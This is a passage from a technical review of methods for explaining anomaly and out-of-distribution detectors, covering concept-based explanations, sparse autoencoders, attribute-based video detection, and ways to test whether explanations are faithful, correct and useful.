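Rombach, Esser and Ommer, in *Making Sense of CNNs*, get this knowledge from pairs of images that share an attribute. Their method explains a frozen network, including what it has discarded, in four steps:

1. They train an autoencoder whose code $r$ contains enough information to rebuild the image.
2. An invertible network $t$ takes $r$ and the frozen network's representation $z$, and computes $v=t(r\mid z)$. Training makes $v$ look like random noise that is independent of $z$, so $v$ describes only what $z$ leaves open.
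3. They keep $z$ fixed, draw random values of $v$, run $t$ backwards and decode the results. Whatever stays the same across these images is in $z$, and whatever varies is something the network has discarded.
4. A second invertible network, $e$, rearranges $r$ into groups of coordinates, one for each concept. For "smiling", the training pairs show either two smiling people or two people who aren't smiling.

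Rombach and colleagues applied this to FaceNet, a face-recognition network. The head's pose varied more in images generated from deeper layers, which is desirable because a person's identity doesn't depend on pose. But glasses remained visible at every layer. They then replaced one concept at a time and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. The average distance was 1.06 for gender and 1.00 for glasses, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for hair colour, beard, age and smiling. FaceNet may therefore fail to recognise someone who puts on glasses. Part of each distance may come from the decoder's errors in rebuilding the image, so the differences between concepts are more informative than the distances themselves.

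In another test, a network learned to classify digits with random colours. Early in training its features responded to the colours, and later they responded mainly to the digit. A detector using the later features would probably be bad at detecting unusual colours.

The inverse is useful here because it lets us see the result of changing one concept while keeping the others fixed. But the concepts' names come from the image pairs, and the information about discarded properties comes from the autoencoder, which has access to the original image.

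### Concepts for explaining a detector

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, learn the concepts first and let people name them afterwards. They look for directions $c_1,\dots,c_m$ in a classifier's intermediate features $\phi(x)$, and score each location in the image by

$$q_i(x)=c_i^\top\phi(x).$$

A small network then rebuilds the features from these concept scores, and the rest of the classifier and the detector run on the rebuilt features. If the detector still works, the concept scores must contain the information it needs. Choi and colleagues call their measure of this detection completeness:

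$$\frac{\text{AUROC with rebuilt features}-0.5}{\text{AUROC with original features}-0.5}.$$

For example, if rebuilding the features lowers the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.86, completeness is 0.9.

The method was tested on a classifier for 50 kinds of animal, with photographs of places as anomalies. The table compares concepts learned only to preserve the classifier's predictions with concepts also trained to preserve the detector's scores. The energy score is a detector that combines all the logits.

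| Detector | Completeness, classifier concepts | Completeness, detector concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |

The classifier concepts preserved at least 97.7% of the classifier's accuracy above chance, but lost up to a third of the detector's advantage over chance. A list of attributes can therefore be nearly enough to explain why a network chose "collie" and still leave out much of what a detector uses.

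Training also rewards concepts that take different values in accepted and flagged images, which makes the explanations easier to read but can make them less faithful. With this reward, completeness fell from 0.965 to 0.943 for the energy detector but rose slightly for the other four detectors tested.

Choi and colleagues explain a decision by using Shapley values to rank the concepts by their contribution to completeness, then comparing the image's concept scores with the average for its predicted class. For images classified as collies, the top two concepts looked like "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". One photograph from the places dataset contained fur, and the energy detector wrongly accepted it because its "furry dog skin" score was as high as a normal collie's.

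Completeness measures whether the concept scores contain enough information for the detector, but not whether the concepts are named correctly. If the direction named "furry dog skin" actually responded to any fine brown texture, the explanation would be wrong but completeness would be the same.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder gets its candidate attributes from the training data, with no image pairs and no examples of anomalies. It takes a feature vector $h$ from a frozen network and computes

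$$a=\text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the positive entries among the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, the squared length of the residual $h-\hat h$. An older version keeps every positive entry but penalises their sum. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form a dictionary of directions, and the code $a$ lists the few needed to rebuild $h$. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person would recognise.

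Oh and colleagues use a code of this kind in their detector, which compares the pattern of a class's core features with that class's average. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train a separate sparse autoencoder on each of several layers. Their score is the cosine similarity between the input's code and the average code of its predicted class, averaged over the layers. A low score indicates an anomaly.

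Both groups tested the same vision transformer architecture with ImageNet-1K as the normal data. The table gives results in percent for the five OOD datasets that both groups used. FPR@95 is the share of anomalies accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images.

| Detector | Textures, AUROC | Textures, FPR@95 | Other four, AUROC | Other four, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 89.3 | 39.3 | 86.5 | 46.1 |
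| Oh and colleagues | 91.1 | 30.4 | 86.3 | 43.6 |
| Karmacharya and colleagues | 95.3 | 20.2 | 87.3 | 43.4 |

Using several layers helps mostly on textures, which Karmacharya and colleagues found easier to separate in earlier layers. Sparsity doesn't fully explain this advantage, because a nearest-neighbour detector gained even more from the extra layers, though its final results were still worse. On a ResNet-50, their method's average AUROC over eight datasets was 89.6%, barely above the 89.3% of the best alternative.

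Oh and colleagues did not try to name individual features, but Karmacharya and colleagues did. They showed the AI model GPT-5.5 the training images that activated each feature most strongly, and used its description of what the images had in common as the feature's label. They then asked the same model whether the labels of the most active features fitted a test image. The labels fitted normal images more often than OOD ones, and the gap was larger in later layers.

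They present the gap as evidence that the labels are meaningful, but it also means the labels are least accurate for the images that need explaining. If a feature labelled "dog's muzzle" responds to a strange machine, an analyst learns that the machine resembles a muzzle in some way, but not what the machine is. The test also used the same model to write and judge the labels, with instructions to reject a label only if it was clearly wrong.

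### How stable the dictionary is

Sparsity is the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues' theorem requires, but it doesn't determine which dictionary is right. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language-model data with different random seeds. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. An analyst who retrained the autoencoder could therefore get a different explanation for the same flag.

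*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction. Together, these features tend to occupy the same region of the feature space each time, but the autoencoders often learn different axes within it, as with $(a,b)$ and $(u,v)$. *Aligned Training* (2026) makes dictionaries more consistent by tying each feature's encoder weights to its decoder weights.

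But a consistent dictionary needn't match human categories. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched 36 sparse autoencoders trained on a language model for features that stood for "starts with this letter" (*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*). Only 5% of the best candidates closely matched their letter. The feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to represent something like "has a b near the start".

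### An attribute that was absent from training

Suppose the features have three directions. The first stands for fur, the second for wheels and the third for something that never appeared in training, so the dictionary has entries only for fur and wheels. A typical image of one class has the features $(2,0,0)$ and the code $(2,0)$.

An anomaly with the features $(2,0,3)$ also gets the code $(2,0)$. This code's cosine similarity with the class average is exactly 1, so a detector that uses only the code will accept the anomaly. The new attribute appears only in the residual, $(0,0,3)$.

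A new attribute may also overlap with a familiar one. If this one points partly in the direction of wheels, the features might be $(2,\,2.4,\,1.8)$. The code is then $(2,\,2.4)$, the similarity falls to 0.64, and the residual's length falls to 1.8. The similarity may be low enough to flag the input, but the explanation would be that the object has wheels, when it actually has an attribute that isn't in the dictionary.

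Neither Oh and colleagues nor Karmacharya and colleagues use the residual in their scores. Their detectors can therefore respond to missing familiar features, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, or to the wrong familiar features being active, but not to anything outside the dictionary.

Normal inputs have residuals too, so adding the residual to the score would help only if new attributes made it larger than usual. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset. For one DINOv2 model with a dictionary of 8,192 features, the residual was 0.39 with 32 active features and 0.30 with 128. A small new detail could easily fail to raise the residual noticeably above these levels. Even a large residual would show that the dictionary is missing something without identifying what. And if the frozen network discards the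 attribute, neither the autoencoder's code nor its residual can reflect it.

Zhang and colleagues tested a milder case by leaving one class, the tench (a fish), out of an autoencoder's training data. Combinations of features learned from other classes could still partly identify the tench. This is encouraging, but they measured how well the combinations matched labelled examples, and someone who had never seen a tench wouldn't know which combination to look for.

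The other two methods have the same limitation. Rombach and colleagues' method has no image pairs for an attribute nobody listed. If the autoencoder encodes that attribute, the invertible network can't discard it, so the attribute must affect coordinates that are unnamed or already represent something else. Choi and colleagues learn their concepts partly from an auxiliary set of anomalies, so they may find a concept for an attribute that appears there but not in the normal data. An attribute missing from both sets would still have no concept of its own.

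### Familiar attributes in a new combination

An input can also be anomalous because of how ordinary attributes combine. Suppose half of the normal images of traffic lights show only the red lamp lit and the other half show only the green lamp lit. If a sparse autoencoder has one feature for each lamp, the normal codes are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the class average is $(0.5,\,0.5)$. A faulty light with both lamps lit has the code $(1,1)$.

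The broken light's code, $(1,1)$, has a cosine similarity of 1 with the class average, while every normal light's code has a similarity of about 0.71. At a layer with these features, Karmacharya and colleagues' score would therefore rate the broken light as more normal than any working one. Oh and colleagues' score would fail in the same way, because it also compares the input with the class average. A nearest-neighbour score on the same codes would detect the fault, since no training image has a code near $(1,1)$, so the failure comes from the scores and not from missing dictionary entries.

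In other cases the dictionary is the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the training data, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. If every red lamp in the training images is at the top, the autoencoder may learn a single feature for "red lamp at the top". The dictionary then has no entry for a red lamp at the bottom, even though both the colour and the position are familiar.

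People who know which combinations of attributes matter can model them directly. *VelocityNet* (2025), a detector for crowd video, groups speeds into halted, slow, normal and fast, and judges them relative to crowd density. Modelling every possible combination is a poor substitute, because twenty yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations, and most of those missing from the training data may be harmless.

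### Speed and pose in security video

Hoshen gave security footage as an example of a setting where experts can choose the attributes themselves. *Attribute-based Representations for Accurate and Interpretable Video Anomaly Detection* (Reiss and Hoshen, 2022) describes a detector that uses two such attributes, velocity and pose. Existing networks find each object in a frame, estimate how its pixels are moving and locate 17 points on each person's body. The detector then compares each object's velocity and pose with those in normal footage. It can also use a third score, based on CLIP features of the object, to cover what these attributes miss.

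The detector rescales each score using normal footage. For each attribute, it takes the highest score of any object in the frame, then adds these highest scores together. The AUROCs below, in percent, are for two datasets of outdoor scenes.

| Features | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| Pose | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| CLIP | 85.4 | 72.5 |
| Velocity and pose | 87.8 | 85.9 |
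| All three | 93.3 | 85.1 |

On ShanghaiTech, velocity alone slightly beat the best earlier method, which scored 84.3%. Many of the anomalies there are cyclists, cars and people running, so choosing velocity as an attribute built relevant knowledge into the detector. A high velocity score is also easy to interpret, because it means that something moved at an unusual speed or in an unusual direction.

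Avenue also includes unusual objects, which speed and pose describe poorly. Adding CLIP features raised the AUROC by 5.5 points, but when the CLIP score causes a flag, the analyst has only a distance between unnamed features to explain it. On ShanghaiTech, adding CLIP lowered the AUROC slightly. Reiss and Hoshen suggest that irrelevant attributes in the CLIP features may be responsible, which would fit the no-free-lunch argument. However, the average of the AUROCs of individual videos rose from 88.8% to 89.6%, so it is unclear whether CLIP made detection worse there.

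The detector also scores each attribute separately, so it can miss new combinations. If the normal footage includes joggers and people standing still, someone riding past on a scooter may have a jogger's speed and a standing person's pose, both of which score as normal. The detector can score only the objects that the first network finds. That network learned from a fixed set of everyday categories, and the detector ignores low-confidence detections, so a sufficiently strange object may never get a velocity or a pose.

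## How to test an explanation of an anomaly

An explanation can name an attribute that people recognise and still be false. If a detector attributes a flag in security video to someone's pose, the analyst needs to know whether the pose produced the score, whether the pose was unusual, and whether knowing about it helps them decide what to do.

### Faithful, correct and useful explanations

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves for a particular input. An explanation is correct if it identifies what is wrong with the input, and useful if it helps the person who has to act on the flag. These standards can conflict. If a detector flags a faulty input for a reason unrelated to the fault, a faithful explanation will give that reason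 and will therefore be incorrect.

To check correctness, we need to know what is wrong with the input, and the surest way to know is to cause the anomaly ourselves:

1. Take an input that the detector accepts and record its attributes. This is easiest if a program rendered the image from known settings.
2. Change one attribute, such as colour, and check that the detector now flags the input. If it doesn't, there is no flag to explain.
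3. Ask the explanation method to rank the attributes by their contribution to the score.
4. Return the top-ranked attribute to its original value and compute the score again.

If $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the changed one and $x''$ the version with the top-ranked attribute restored, the share of the increase that the restoration undoes is

$$R=\frac{s(x')-s(x'')}{s(x')-s(x)}.$$

The test can't separate faithfulness from correctness when only one attribute has changed. Restoring any other attribute does nothing, because it already has its original value, so $R$ measures only whether the explanation named the changed attribute.

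The two differ when the change has a side effect. Suppose someone edits a photograph of a blue metal part to make the part green, and the software leaves compression noise in the repainted area. The detector's threshold is 10, the original photograph scores 4 and the edited one scores 14. The results below are invented.

| Explanation | Score after undoing what it cites | $R$ | Faithful? | Correct? | Useful for sorting parts by colour? |
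|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 13 | 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compression noise | 5 | 0.9 | Yes | No | No |
| Something in the repainted area | 4 | 1.0 | Yes | Only about the location | No |

The explanation "colour" is correct, but it would mislead anyone who relied on the detector to catch green parts, since the green part scores only 5 without the noise. "Compression noise" would not help someone sorting parts, but a developer would need to know about it to fix the detector. Repainting the part in its original blue would be a good control. If the score still rose, the editing process would be responsible, not the colour.

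In *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hornauer and Belagiannis changed known attributes in this way. They trained a decoder to turn a classifier's features into a heatmap of unfamiliar regions, then raised the brightness or lowered the contrast of test images. More of the heatmap lit up as the changes got stronger, which is encouraging, but they judged the heatmaps by eye instead of scoring them.

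### Faithfulness measures can disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three common faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the score when the input changes. Comprehensiveness removes what the explanation cites and checks whether the score falls, much as the restoration test does. Sufficiency keeps only what the explanation cites and checks whether the score stays high.

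Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors and a vibration sensor, and its anomaly score is the vibration deviation plus the larger of the two temperature deviations. During a fault, both temperatures deviate by 6 and the vibration by 4, so the score is 10. One explanation cites the first temperature sensor and another cites vibration.

| Explanation | Score after restoring the cited reading | Score with only that reading abnormal |
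|---|---|---|
| First temperature sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Vibration | 6 | 4 |

Vibration scores higher on comprehensiveness, because restoring one temperature reading has no effect while the other is still high, but the temperature sensor scores higher on sufficiency. Restoring readings in groups would show that temperature matters more than vibration. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure has to be justified by the setting. An engineer needs comprehensiveness to find out what would stop the alarm, and sufficiency to find out what could have set it off alone.

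Removing features can create inputs unlike the training data. This is a particular problem for anomaly detection, because a blacked-out patch is itself unusual and may raise the anomaly score. Whatever replaces the removed features therefore has to look normal.

### Tests on machine sounds and logs

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) compares two anomaly detectors on recordings of an industrial wood planer, in which the anomalies were broken, stuck or unevenly thick boards. Both detectors are autoencoders that score a recording by its reconstruction error. One is an ordinary autoencoder, and the other was trained to fill in masked parts of the recording. The paper applies six explanation methods to each.

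To test faithfulness, researchers replaced the highlighted parts of a recording with the model's own reconstruction of those parts, as a stand-in for normal sound. The faithfulness score is the share of the reconstruction error that this replacement removes, so a fall in error from 10 to 4 would score 0.6. To test correctness, they compared the highlighted times with intervals that people had marked as anomalous in 46 recordings.

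The masked autoencoder's explanations did better on both tests. Its best F-score for matching the marked intervals was 0.63, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary autoencoder. Its average AUROC for detection was slightly lower (0.864 against 0.885 over five training runs), but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Among the explanation methods, a saliency map, which uses the gradient of the error, matched the marked intervals best, and a map of the error itself was the most faithful.

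The faithfulness test is probably biased towards the error map, because it replaces the parts that have the largest errors with the model's own output, which the model can probably reproduce well. An autoencoder may also reproduce part of an anomaly, in which case the replacement isn't normal. In one version of the test, Elrashid and colleagues replaced only segments that overlapped the marked intervals, so that version couldn't show whether the detector had relied on sound outside them. Splicing in normal sound recorded from the same machine would be a stronger test.

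Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) point out a similar problem with their own test in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*. They divided the sounds of 14 kinds of machine into five frequency bands, removed one band at a time and measured the change in the detector's output. They then checked whether each explanation method gave more weight to the bands whose removal changed the output more. The rank correlation was 0.884 for occlusion and between 0.40 and 0.54 for the other three methods. But occlusion also blanks out patches of the input and measures the change in the output, so the test nearly repeats the method it evaluates.

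For two kinds of toy train, detection improved when Buck and colleagues left out the highest band and retrained the detector. They suggest that this band contained distracting noise. If so, a faithful explanation of the original detector might highlight the band even though it had nothing to do with the fault.

A fall in the score also means little without a comparison, since removing almost anything might lower it. *NLLog* (2026), a detector for computer logs, compares its top-ranked sentences with random and bottom-ranked ones. On one dataset, deleting top-ranked sentences lowered the anomaly probability by 0.55 on average. Adding only the top-ranked sentence, however, beat adding a random one by only 0.03. The ranking is better than chance, but one sentence explains little of the score.

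### Detectors that succeed for the wrong reasons

*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on faults that engineers caused on purpose. Its benchmark, SHAD, contains 215 time series from a data-storage system, each with 171 measurements recorded every minute for about 18 hours. The engineers disconnected disks, disrupted servers' network connections and killed software processes, so they knew which components they had targeted.

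Of the 18 detectors tested, Stanzione and colleagues chose three that performed well and worked in different ways: one reconstructs the data, one predicts it and one groups it into clusters. They ranked the measurements by their contribution to each detector's anomaly score and compared the rankings with the engineers' labels. The rankings matched the labels hardly better than random ones did.

This is strong evidence that a good detector can be a poor guide to where a fault started, but it doesn't show that the rankings were unfaithful. The labels cover only the components that the engineers disrupted directly, and a server failure can disturb measurements across the whole system. If a detector responded to those knock-on effects, a faithful explanation of its score could be marked wrong. Returning the labelled measurements to normal and recomputing the score would help to distinguish faithful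 rankings from unfaithful ones.

The results for different faults are also hard to compare. The rankings did best when several software processes failed at once, but those faults affected an average of 140 of the 171 measurements, so a random guess would be right 82% of the time. Single disk failures affected an average of only 4, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

The benchmark includes a rough test of whether explanations are useful, with language models in place of engineers. The models were bad at naming the type of fault, with an average F1-score of 21% for the best way of presenting the data. Telling them which components were affected raised the score by only about 5 points. Engineers who know the system might benefit much more. One could test this by giving them flagged faults with and without explanations and comparing how quickly they choose the right repair.

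In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues looked for detectors that are right for the wrong reasons. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended gestures. They scored each detector by taking its AUROC and subtracting the similarity between its heatmap and the true defect, so a high score means good detection with a poor explanation. On photographs of bottles, an autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.95 but a similarity of only about 0.26. In one image, it ignored a large contamination in the middle of the bottle and responded to fine details near the edge. However, a high score could also mean that the heatmap misrepresented a detector that had found the defect.

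A later paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), tested an explanation by acting on it. The detector compared the pixels of a product photograph with those of normal photographs and averaged an F1-score of 0.92 across five kinds of product. A heatmap mostly highlighted the real defects, but also some of the background. The researchers then divided the anomaly score among image frequencies as well as pixels, and found that the background contribution came mainly from very fine detail unrelated to the defects.

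They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail. The F1-score fell to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. When they blurred every image before scoring it, the F1-score was 0.94 with the old method and 0.93 with the new one. This is good evidence that the explanation was faithful, because removing the detail named in the explanation made the detector robust to the change. Recalibrating the threshold might also have recovered some of the missed defects, since the new method lowered the anomaly scores of all the images.

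### Checking counts and written claims

Some explanations are specific enough for a person to check. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, built a detector for structural defects, such as scratches, and logical ones, such as missing parts. It combines several scores based on appearance with one based on counting objects. For a logical defect, it reports the count that contributed most to the counting score, such as "label: 0 vs. 2" when a product should have two labels but has none.

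The explanation identified the right type of defect, logical or structural, for 73.8% of anomalies on average. For boxes of pushpins the figure was 52.9%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper presents the overall result as evidence of faithfulness, but agreement with the true defect type measures correctness. The paper illustrates the counts with examples but doesn't report how often the counts were right.

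An explanation based on a count could be incorrect or unfaithful. In two normal photographs of screw bags with identical parts, the system counted different numbers of nuts. If a miscount like this caused a flag, the explanation would be faithful but incorrect. An explanation that cited a real shortage of nuts would be correct but unfaithful if the appearance scores had caused the flag. This is plausible because removing the counting score lowered the AUROC for logical defects only from 89.0% to 85.6%. One could test for this by setting the count to its normal value by hand without changing the photograph. If the anomaly score hardly fell, the count wasn't the main reason for the flag.

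*AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates the checking of written explanations. A small language model extracts the text's claims about the type and location of a defect, and a fixed rule compares them with the true answers. The resulting score measures correctness, although the paper calls it "faithfulness". If the verdict is right, one wrong claim halves the score. An explanation consisting only of "this is anomalous" gets full marks, so the paper also measures completeness, on which such an explanation gets half marks.

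The automatic correctness scores had rank correlations of about 0.94 with those of two human experts. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to 11,586 explanations, models specialised for anomaly detection were not consistently better than general-purpose ones. But the method never changes the image, so it can't show whether the defect a model describes is the reason for its decision.

### The missing test of invertibility

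A literature search found no study that compares invertible and non-invertible encoders on the same test of anomaly explanations. The closest studies leave the question open. *CeFlow* reports that its flow produced counterfactuals faster and more stably than other methods, and gives the flow's exact inverse as a likely reason, but it doesn't explain an anomaly detector. *U-Flow* (2022) does detect anomalies, but its flow can be run backwards only to the features of another network, not to the image. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) uses flows for the attributes but other kinds of generative model for the images.

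Elrashid and colleagues' comparison of two autoencoders could serve as a template. One could train two residual networks with the same layers and number of outputs on the same normal images, and limit the stretching in only one to guarantee that it is invertible. The other network might keep nearly as much information anyway, so one would also need to train probes to measure how well each attribute can be recovered from each network's features. Both detectors should use the same anomaly score, with thresholds that flag 5% of normal inputs.

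The test would change one attribute at a time, by different amounts, and include the control edits. Each encoder would get the same attribution method and the same kind of learned decoder for counterfactuals. The invertible encoder would also be tested with its exact inverse. One could rank the attributes by how much each differs between the counterfactual and the flagged input, relative to that attribute's normal variation.

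If the invertible encoder did better than the ordinary encoder when both used a learned decoder, that would suggest that the invertibility constraint helps, and the probes could show whether retained information was the reason. If the exact inverse did better than the learned decoder on the same encoder, the benefit would come from exact decoding. The explanations should be compared on changes that both detectors flag, with the missed changes reported separately. Otherwise an encoder that catches only obvious changes could seem better at explaining anomalies because its cases are easier.
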